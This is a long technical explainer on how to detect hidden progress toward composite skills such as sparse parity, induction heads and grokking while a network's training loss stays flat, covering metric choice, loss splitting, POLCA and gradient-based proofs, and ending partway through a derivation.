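# Detecting hidden progress toward composite skills while the training loss is flat

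## What loss plateaus, composite skills and progress measures are

A loss plateau is a long stretch of a neural network's training in which the measured error barely changes. Many plateaus end abruptly, with most of the improvement coming in a small part of the run. This often happens when a network has to learn a skill whose parts do little to reduce the error until all of them are in place. In some well-studied cases the network makes steady progress the whole time, but the error doesn't show it. Researchers have been looking for measures that do, partly to understand how networks learn and partly in the hope of forecasting new abilities. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) connects this hope to safety, arguing that if abilities can form abruptly, so can undesired or dangerous behavior.

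### Training in plain words

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training feeds the network small batches of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a coarser measure than the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and most research on plateaus compares checkpoints from a single run.

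Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from selected earlier positions in the text. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in nats, and the reported loss is an average over many tokens.

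### Two composite skills

A composite skill works only when several component skills or computations work together. Parity is the clearest example. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them, but the network isn't told which ones. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several sizes of this problem, including strings of 50 bits where only 3 matter, so there are 19,600 possible triples.

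Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant bits does not improve accuracy. Suppose bits 4, 17 and 31 matter and a learner has correctly found 4 and 17. The product of those two bits equals the answer exactly when bit 31 is +1, which happens half the time, so the learner does no better than chance. In general, if χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in a set S, the average of χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x) over random inputs is 1 when S′ = S and 0 for every other set. A guess with two of the three right bits therefore has the same correlation with the answer as a guess with none. Small networks still learn the task, usually after a long stretch of flat loss, and Barak and colleagues prove for some architectures that the gradient contains weak information about the right bits from the start of training.

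Induction heads provide an example of a composite skill in language models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of B then carries the record "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies B. Without the record, it could match only on the tokens themselves, and it would attend to the earlier A instead of B. The record has to exist before the induction head can read it, so in a standard transformer the skill takes at least two layers.

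Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and never form in one-layer models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version in which three directions in weight space account for the head's emergence. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so at least in that setting, the wait has a regular cause rather than being a matter of luck.

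### Three plateaus that look alike

In most of the parity experiments, every batch consists of new random strings, so memorizing old examples does not help, and the training loss estimates the same quantity as the loss on unseen data. A flat curve therefore means that the network cannot yet do the task on any data.

Grokking produces a different plateau, in which the network fits its training examples early but its loss on unseen examples stays high until much later. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes over the training data. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) measures the delay as the time to reach a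 chosen accuracy on unseen data divided by the time to reach it on training data, and warns that this ratio depends on the accuracy chosen.

The weights change for different reasons during these two plateaus. When a network trains on fresh data, it is still getting examples wrong, and those errors drive the updates. During grokking, the training errors have almost vanished, and much of the remaining change can come from weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. The same task can show both plateaus, since Barak and colleagues' networks also grokked when trained repeatedly on a limited set of parity examples. An explanation of one plateau should therefore not be applied to the other without further evidence.

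A benchmark score can stay flat while the loss keeps falling. Zhao points out that if the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, accuracy can remain at zero because some wrong answer still ranks slightly higher. A small further increase in that probability then makes the score jump. Graphs of such jumps also often have model size on the horizontal axis rather than training time.

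In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the reported "emergent abilities" of large language models were artefacts of this kind of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. Checking a smoother score takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before examining the network's internals.

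### Three meanings of "flat"

Calling the loss "flat" can mean that its slope is zero, smaller than the noise, or too small to see on a plot.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) credits Fukumizu and Amari with an early analysis, published in 2000, that attributes plateaus to critical points. Composite skills produce these points naturally. Suppose a skill's benefit is the product of two strengths, a and b. The benefit of raising a is proportional to b, and vice versa, so when both are zero, raising either one alone has no benefit. When both are 0.01, doubling them is a large relative change in the network, but it only raises the product from 0.0001 to 0.0004.

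*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds a loss landscape with a flat region and a sharp cliff in a simplified attention model. One of the model's two parameters sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and the other sets how strongly the second layer looks for a match. The loss is flat where both are near zero, which corresponds to the first plateau in training, and the cliff is where both are around 1. Real training runs pass near critical points but seldom sit on one, so the slope is rarely exactly zero.

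The loss can also be falling by less than the sampling noise. Each reported loss is computed on a finite batch, and its random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. A fall smaller than that error is invisible in the raw curve, though a larger evaluation set would reveal it. The weights can also accumulate a signal that is lost in the noise at each step. Barak and colleagues sketch this by modelling a weight as a random walk with a small steady drift β and noise of size σ per step. After t steps the drift has contributed βt and the noise about σ√t, so the drift is larger once t exceeds (σ/β)². If the drift is a hundredth of the noise, that takes about 10,000 steps.

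Finally, the slope may be too small to see at the scale of the plot. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, removes sampling noise by computing the expected loss over all possible inputs. The networks learn a target that depends on a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. Kumar scores each network by how well it has found the worst-recovered direction, with 1 for a perfect result. For one target, the average score over fifty starting points rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its initial value of one. The new features were already usable, since refitting only the last layer gave an error of 0.455 at update 200, compared with 0.829 at the start. Whether the loss counts as flat depends on the chosen threshold, and Kumar uses a tolerance of 5%, with a stricter 1% line for comparison.

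Averaging can also hide progress in language models. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so even gaining an ability such as arithmetic would barely change it. If a new skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, the average falls by 0.0002 nats. Measuring the loss separately on the relevant tokens can reveal this kind of progress. Near a critical point, splitting the loss may show nothing, in which case the evidence has to come from the weights or internal activations.

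### Two definitions of a progress measure

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training algorithm's state that is predictive of the time to convergence. Formally, ρ is a progress measure if its value at step t is not statistically independent of the remaining time t_c − t, where t_c is the step at which training succeeds. The condition is deliberately weak. In their example, a program tries every candidate set of bits in a fixed order, and the step number alone is a progress measure because it shows how much of the list remains. Only a memoryless search has no progress measure, because its remaining time never depends on what has happened so far. This weak definition suited the paper's purpose, which was to refute the idea that networks learn parity by searching at random until they hit the answer.

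Nanda and colleagues take the term from Barak and colleagues but add requirements. Their progress measures are "metrics that precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than the behavior does. The step counter would not qualify, because counting steps does not cause the transition. Their definition is also closer to what an engineer would want, but it demands less predictive power. A quantity can rise before the transition in one run and help cause it without indicating whether the transition is a hundred or ten thousand steps away. The earlier definition requires a measure to predict timing, and showing that it does generally takes many runs that succeed at different times.

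A working definition of a progress measure is a number computed from the network's state that changes before the loss does and helps predict when the network will learn the skill.

### What a useful measure needs

A useful measure has to change early, and correlation with when the skill appears is not enough. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows this with 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The step at which the previous-token head formed and the step at which the loss crossed a well-chosen threshold ranked the runs equally well by when induction would appear. But the head formed a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, while the loss crossed its threshold a median of 50 steps before. Howe calls this interval the lead time, and a rule with almost no lead time detects the skill as it appears instead of forecasting it.

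The measure should also be related to what causes the skill to appear. Many quantities drift in one direction during training, so they will correlate with any later event. In grokking runs, Howe found that the overall size of the weights gave good warning under ordinary conditions, but its median lead was zero when the experiments held that size fixed. A measure tied to the mechanism is more likely to keep working when the training recipe changes.

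A progress measure must be computable before the outcome is known, and much of the literature does not meet this requirement. Nanda and colleagues built their measures for modular addition from the few frequencies that the finished network used, and they say that they cannot predict when the transition will come. Kumar's alignment score depends on the hidden directions, which only the experimenter knows. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are similarly retrospective, because researchers study the completed mechanism and then go back through the saved checkpoints. Such work is good evidence that progress was hidden, but weak evidence that anyone could have used that progress as a warning at the time. Barak and colleagues avoid this problem with one of their parity measures, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value, which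 can be computed without knowing the right bits.

The last requirement is that a progress measure should not signal progress when the skill never arrives. Barak and colleagues ran a simple version of this check, comparing weight movement in real parity training with movement in training on pure noise, and the two were clearly distinguishable. Howe ran a stricter test on runs designed so that induction could not form. In one artificial language, the previous-token head was absent from all ten runs, so there were no false alarms. In another, where knowing the previous token helps prediction even without induction, the head formed in all ten runs, causing a false alarm each time. A component that is necessary for a composite skill can also form for unrelated reasons.

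## Splitting the loss by subtask and by example

Averaging and all-or-nothing scoring can hide a network's progress. Researchers can often reveal it from the network's outputs at saved checkpoints alone, by grading the answers more finely or plotting a separate curve for each part of the task.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) considers a language model whose probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and the errors are roughly independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases exact-match accuracy from 3% to 33%, and raising it to 0.95 increases accuracy to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls smoothly from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Small test sets make the jump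 in accuracy look more sudden. At p = 0.25, a model gets about one five-token answer in 1,000 right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, used either exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability. Finally, they produced the effect on purpose in image-compressing networks. The networks'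 reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but counting only the images with an error below a cutoff produced what looked like a sudden new ability.

These experiments compare models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one training run. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the choice of analysis created some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models cannot have them. An all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, but the smoother score is better for spotting progress early.

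### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Changing the metric does not remove every flat stretch. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam benchmark with four options per question, all three models stayed near 25% until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability they assigned to the correct option had the same threshold, so all-or-nothing grading did not cause the flat stretch.

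The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues point out that this need not mean progress on the task. A model that puts all its probability on a random option out of four averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, even though neither model's probabilities carry any information about the answer. This weakens a 2023 result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the Brier score to show that the jumps in another model family, LaMDA, disappeared under a continuous metric.

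Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps during the training of Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints. They tested ten random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose abruptly between two neighboring checkpoints. This suggests sudden learning, but a plot of probability can hide early progress too. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it lowers the cross-entropy loss by 6.9 nats.

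Baherwani and colleagues avoid this problem in an experiment on an artificial task. They trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three of the 16 input bits. Its cross-entropy loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops, and cross-entropy has no threshold that could create them. When they plotted the loss for each output bit separately, they found that each drop in the total loss occurred when the network learned one more bit.

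In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared finished networks instead. They trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data, and recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer. That score is continuous, but at many model sizes the networks still fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. The same happened with a 500-million-parameter language model, Qwen2.5, when they reset its final layers in 80 ways and retrained it on data that included some MMLU questions. These results are little help in understanding the course of any single run, but they show that averaging over seeds can mislead, since the mean rises fairly smoothly with model size even where most individual networks either succeed or fail.

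Even a jump in a continuous metric doesn't show whether the model's internal mechanism changed at that moment. Barez and colleagues consider this an open question.

### Skills that need every part

Exact-match scoring multiplies probabilities because the grader demands every token. A composite skill can have the same mathematics for a different reason, namely that it doesn't work until the network has all its parts. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe this with a toy model. A skill has n independent parts, and at each training step the network learns any missing part with probability p and never forgets it. The probability that it has a given part by step t is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has all of them is

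P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 8, this gives:

| Training steps | Probability of having a given part | Average number of parts | Probability of having all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 6.9 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 0.67 |

By step 100 the network has typically learned five of the eight parts, but a test of the whole skill would almost always show no progress. The time needed to learn the whole skill grows slowly with the number of parts. The chance of having the whole skill passes one half after 69 steps with one part, 248 with eight and 315 with sixteen, so each doubling of the number of parts adds roughly 70 steps.

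Independence is a strong assumption. In many skills, some parts depend on others, as the induction head depends on the previous-token head. If the network could only start on each part after finishing the one before, learning all eight would take 800 steps on average instead of about 270.

Okawa and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and three variants that each changed one attribute. In the hardest test, the model had to draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two attributes. Three classifiers judged the shape, color and size of the generated images, so the measurement needed only the model's outputs.

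The model drew rough shapes and sizes correctly by the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), but its images stayed mostly red until about the tenth. It began to draw small blue triangles only around epoch 40. A score that multiplies the three classifier probabilities stays low and then jumps. Averaging them instead suggests steady progress, which Okawa and colleagues call deceptive. A model that always gets the shape and size right but the color wrong would average two-thirds, although it can't do the task.

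The three separate curves are more useful than either combined score because they identify color as the bottleneck. They also show that one late part largely determined when the whole skill appeared, whereas in the toy model the parts arrive at random times. A further test on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair color as the attributes, reproduced the pattern only partly. The model learned one unseen combination before it had fitted the combinations in its training data.

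Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, found that whether a network learns simple skills before their combinations depends on the training data. Their transformers applied a sequence of functions to a string of six tokens. Each of the sequence's five positions offered four functions or no operation, giving 3,125 possible sequences. A network trained on single functions and very few combinations learned short sequences before long ones, but one trained on 25 random sequences generalized to the longer ones first. With 50 random sequences, this reversed order disappeared.

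A likely reason is that random sequences are mostly long. Only 20 of the 3,125 sequences apply exactly one function, so a random sample of 25 will usually contain none of them. Watching the short sequences would have given no early sign of progress on the long ones.

### Sharp changes under a smooth average

Averaging the loss across tasks can hide many separate jumps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small parity tasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but at different times, so the weighted average declined smoothly. The transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition for a single task.

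Frequent tasks were generally learned first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Minniti and colleagues explain this with what they call quanta, reusable computations that a network acquires suddenly. Examples that need the same computation push the weights in the same direction, so the push is stronger when those examples are more common. The time to acquire a quantum is then proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by the share of examples that need it. On this account, the loss on a rare skill can stay at its starting value for a long time while the average loss keeps falling.

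In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks, using NAND, a logical operation that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. On the highlighted task, the loss fell in two steps, with a pause near half a bit. Before the network can compute either parity, the best it can do is predict 1 with probability three-quarters, for a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the task's own parity, it can predict the answer with certainty whenever that parity is 0. When that parity is 1, the answer depends entirely on the shared parity, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average loss is half a bit. The first drop therefore shows partial progress before the network has solved the task.

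The order of learning again depended on the data. When combined tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as the tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When combined tasks were five times as frequent, it learned most of them first.

Minniti and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers as English words, and used its gradients at saved checkpoints to extract 13 candidate quanta. Three formed almost entirely in the first interval between checkpoints, and the others formed at separate times between roughly 250 and 1,500 steps. Their average progress closely tracked the improvement in loss on unseen examples (r = 0.991), though two quantities that both rise during the same run will often correlate strongly. The method has not been tested on natural language, and Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually.

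There is some evidence of such steps in real language-model training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) follows the loss on individual tokens in their contexts and finds that it tends to drop from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training, at widely different times for different tokens. The paper plots fifty tokens with a strong signal, five from each of ten intervals of training, so the plots can't show how common the steps are. The loss histories of a million tokens are public, so a fuller count is possible.

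### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

A single token can depend on several skills, so its loss curve can also mix several changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for separating these changes called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It requires weights and gradients from many checkpoints, not just the network's outputs.

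The method first chooses a set of directions in weight space, each a way of changing all the weights together. At each of a series of checkpoints, it adds the direction in which the loss curves most strongly, excluding those already in the set. Kangaslahti and colleagues then drop the directions along which the average loss increased over the run, because these mostly reflect the weights oscillating.

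Next, POLCA divides each token's change in loss among the directions. For a token x, a direction b and weights θ_t at checkpoint t, the share is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩.

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b before the next checkpoint. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.01, the movement lowers the token's loss by 0.02. For another token with a slope of +2, the same movement raises the loss by 0.02, and the two changes cancel in the average. Adding up a token's shares over time produces one curve per direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call the token's projected loss.

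The method first removes the tokens whose projected loss rises along a given direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining tokens whose curves for that direction have similar shapes. It runs separately for each direction, so a token that needs several skills can belong to several groups.

The date of a breakthrough is the step where a curve's change over the next Δ steps exceeds its change over the previous Δ steps by the most. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average date for its tokens falls after the ordinary loss has flattened. For a falling curve, the formula as printed selects the point where a drop levels off, so it could also count a slow drop that began before the plateau as a hidden breakthrough.

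Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the output digits largely by position but did not isolate the digits that require a carry. In its best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with the roughly 47% expected by chance for tens and hundreds digits. In POLCA's best cluster, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, and the cluster contained about 74% of the carry tokens that the algorithm had not discarded as outliers. The ordinary loss flattened after about 1,000 steps, and the last column of the table below gives the share of clusters with a breakthrough after that point. The table also includes an older method that assigns loss changes to single weights.

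| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The row for random directions shows that they recover the carrying skill almost as well as the method's own directions, so that finding doesn't depend much on how the method picks them. The number of hidden breakthroughs does depend on that choice, so the 35.5% figure is partly a result of the directions chosen.

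For language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on English Wikipedia and followed the loss on 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Several clusters had sudden changes in projected loss at different times, whereas clusters of ordinary loss curves had breakthroughs only very early in training. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from addition because natural text has no known subtasks, like carries, to check the clusters against, and the researchers refined the cluster labels by hand.

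A hidden breakthrough of this kind is also not a sudden gain in what the model can do. The ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, presumably because changes along other directions smoothed out the step. The method takes its directions from checkpoints across the whole run and clusters complete curves, so these experiments describe finished runs and do not test whether the method can give early warning.

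### What splitting the outputs can miss

Finding progress in the outputs requires splitting the loss the right way, and sometimes even the right split doesn't reveal it. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues plotted the ordinary loss separately for digits with and without a carry, and the curves were hard to tell apart even with the correct labels. For ordinary text, there is usually no list of skills to split by. Smaller groups also give noisier loss curves.

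Splitting the loss works best where a partial solution already improves some of the answers. For example, a network learning to add up numbers in a moving window can get part of the output right long before the rest. The loss on the NAND tasks paused at half a bit for a similar reason, since knowing one part was enough to determine half the answers. A partial solution to parity doesn't improve any of the answers. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, splitting the loss by output bit showed which bit the network had just learned, but the loss for that bit also stayed flat before dropping suddenly.

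## Proofs of hidden progress in sparse parity learning

Splitting the loss reveals nothing about a single parity, so the evidence that networks improve during its plateau comes from their weights and from mathematical proofs, beginning with those of Barak and colleagues. The proofs apply to simplified networks, but they show where the improvement comes from and let us calculate how flat the plateau is.

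### Why partial answers earn nothing

In the (n, k)-parity problem, the n input bits are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label y is χ_S(x), the product of the k bits in a hidden set S. If S′ is a wrong guess for S, its parity χ_S′(x) has no correlation with the label. In the product χ_S(x)·χ_S′(x), every bit in both sets appears twice and cancels, because its square is 1. This leaves the product of the bits that are in only one of the sets, and there is at least one such bit because the sets differ. That bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the other bits are, so the product averages to zero.

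The difficulty is computational. Picking out one of the 19,600 triples in the 50-bit problem takes only about 14 bits of information, and each label supplies up to one. If the labels contain no errors, a program can treat them as linear equations and solve for S by Gaussian elimination. But an algorithm that has access only to noisy averages over the data needs a number of queries that grows like n^k, and gradient descent with noisy gradients is an algorithm of this kind. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained still learned parity when 49% of the labels were wrong, a noise level at which Gaussian elimination would fail.

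### Evidence against random search

Training might make no progress during the plateau, with noise from random batches changing the weights until they happen to reach a solution. Barak and colleagues first tested this hypothesis without looking inside the networks.

The experiments used problems with n bits, of which k mattered, with n up to 30 and k from two to four. They covered 15 kinds of network: six two-layer networks, eight single neurons with unusual activation functions, and one network that multiplies k linear functions together. For every combination of network, problem, batch size, initialization and loss function, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. That standard is lenient, but the result is hard to reconcile with random search through weight space. The probability that random starting weights are close to a correct solution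 shrinks exponentially with n, whereas the training time on these small problems grew only as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k.

Guessing sets of k bits at random would also take about n^k tries, so the scaling alone doesn't show whether training makes hidden progress or searches at random. The distribution of training times is more informative. Random guessing is more likely to succeed on the first try than on any given later try, and with 19,600 candidates, about 51 runs in a million would succeed immediately. In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that finished much sooner than the median. They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random data, and the training times clustered closely. Changing the starting weights made a much larger difference, whereas the data should have mattered more if training were a random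 search driven by noise in the data.

Random search would also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons, since each could search on its own. In problems with 30 to 50 bits, three of them relevant, the researchers varied the number of neurons from one to three million. Training time stopped improving at large widths, and the main benefit of width was fewer very slow runs. Width can still speed up learning, which is a weaker claim than a proportional speedup. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), larger networks learned a harder parity, with six relevant bits out of 100, faster than smaller ones.

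### What the gradient contains at the start

Barak and colleagues find that the population gradient, the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, steers the networks toward the right bits, so they don't have to guess. Their simplest example is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum w·x if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is −y·ŷ, where y is the label and ŷ is the output, so it falls when the two agree. All the weights start at 1, and n is odd to avoid ties.

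A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 elsewhere. The population gradient for weight i is therefore

g_i = −E[ y · x_i · 1(x_1 + … + x_n > 0) ],

where the last factor is 1 if most bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. Since y is the product of the relevant bits, multiplying it by x_i has one of two effects. If bit i is relevant, the two copies cancel and leave a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product grows to k + 1 bits. The gradient for each weight thus measures how strongly the majority vote of all the bits correlates with a product of either k − 1 or k + 1 of them.

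Such correlations are called Fourier coefficients. For a function f on bit strings and a set T of bit positions, the coefficient is f̂(T) = E[f(x)·χ_T(x)]. The majority function outputs +1 or −1, whichever value most bits have, and its coefficients are larger for small sets than for large ones. With five bits, its coefficient is 0.375 for a single bit and 0.125 in magnitude for three bits. If two of the five bits are relevant, the gradient is half these values, 0.1875 for relevant weights and 0.0625 for irrelevant ones. The gradient therefore already separates the relevant bits from the others, even though the neuron can't compute parity by itself.

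The general definition compares the two kinds of set. A function f has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every set S⁻ made by removing one element from S and every set S⁺ made by adding one. If the slope of the neuron's activation has such a gap, then a gradient estimate with an error below γ/2 on every weight is enough to find S, because its k largest entries in size belong to the relevant bits.

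For majority, the coefficient for k − 1 bits is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the one for k + 1 bits, and the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). For 51 bits with four relevant, the formulas give a gradient of about 0.00115 for relevant weights and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones. Both are tiny compared with the noise, since each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. It takes about 380,000 examples for the standard error to shrink to the size of the relevant gradient.

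In general, the number of examples grows like 1/γ², or about n^(k−1), and each example requires work on n weights. The total is about n^k operations, close to the known lower limit for this kind of algorithm. Using the gradient therefore doesn't avoid the work of searching, but it lets training spread that work over many steps, each of which contributes a little.

Flipping every bit flips the majority vote, so its coefficients are zero for sets of even size. When k is 3, the relevant sets have two and four elements, so the gap is zero unless a bias term, a constant added to the neuron's input, breaks the symmetry. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) extends the calculation to neurons that start with only a few nonzero weights.

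The gradient also depends on the input distribution, and uniform random bits are close to a worst case. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) considers bits with a nonzero mean μ, for which the gradient is proportional to μ^(k−1) for relevant weights and μ^(k+1) for irrelevant ones. With μ = 0.5, relevant weights receive four times the gradient of irrelevant ones, regardless of n.

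### What the proof for two-layer networks covers

Barak and colleagues use the gap to prove a learning guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks when k is even and n is odd and sufficiently large. Their proof relies on an unusual training schedule. The first step uses a batch of order n^k log n examples and enough weight decay to erase the starting weights. The first layer then consists almost entirely of the gradient, in which the relevant bits stand out. After that step, only the second layer trains.

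This first step is an extreme case of hidden progress. The network starts with pairs of neurons that cancel, so its output is zero. After the step, the second layer is zero, so the output is still zero. The hinge loss, which penalizes answers that are wrong or not confident enough, is therefore exactly 1 before and after the step. But the first layer has changed from random weights to features that the second layer can combine into the parity.

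In ordinary training, every layer changes at once and each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. The theorem doesn't show that these small, noisy steps add up in the same way. For more realistic starting weights, the evidence for a Fourier gap is numerical. The researchers computed exact population gradients over every possible input, which is feasible only for small n. With 15 bits and Gaussian or uniform starting weights, a substantial share of neurons had gaps comparable to the majority function's. These calculations used a looser definition of the gap, which guarantees that the largest gradient entry belongs to a relevant bit but not that all k relevant bits stand out.

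In ten runs with a single sine-wave neuron, the gap was positive at the start and grew during training. Barak and colleagues note that their theory does not explain this growth. The growth suggests that changing the weights can strengthen the signal, whereas the proof uses only a single gradient taken at a fixed starting point.

### A plateau that can be solved exactly

Barak and colleagues designed a network called the disjoint-PolyNet to follow a plateau from beginning to end. It divides the n bits into k blocks of n′ = n/k bits, and the task places one relevant bit in each block. The network takes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the k sums together. It still has to find the right bit among n′ candidates in every block, so there are (n′)^k possible answers.

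The population loss has a simple form because the blocks are independent. Take one block and multiply its weighted sum by its relevant bit. The relevant term becomes the relevant weight, since the bit's square is 1, and all the other terms average to zero. Across the blocks, the average of the label times the output is therefore v_1·v_2·…·v_k, where v_i is the relevant weight in block i. The loss is minus this product. Its slope is zero for every irrelevant weight, and each relevant weight follows

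dv_i/dt = the product of the other relevant weights.

This equation describes gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. It has the same structure as the earlier example of a skill whose benefit is the product of two strengths. Each weight grows slowly until the others have grown.

Suppose k = 3 and every weight starts at 1. The three relevant weights then stay equal, and their common value u satisfies du/dt = u². The solution, u(t) = 1/(1 − t), doubles by t = 0.5 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

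The error depends on how u compares with the irrelevant weights, which remain at 1. Within a block, the irrelevant bits add up to a random sum of typical size √(n′ − 1). The block has the wrong sign when this sum is larger in size than the relevant bit's contribution, ±u, and has the opposite sign. The final answer is right when an even number of blocks are wrong. If q is the probability that u exceeds the size of the random sum, the error is ½ − ½q³. For the error to fall to 49%, q³ must reach 0.02, so q must be about 0.27. Under a normal approximation for the sum, this happens at u ≈ 0.347·√(n′ − 1).

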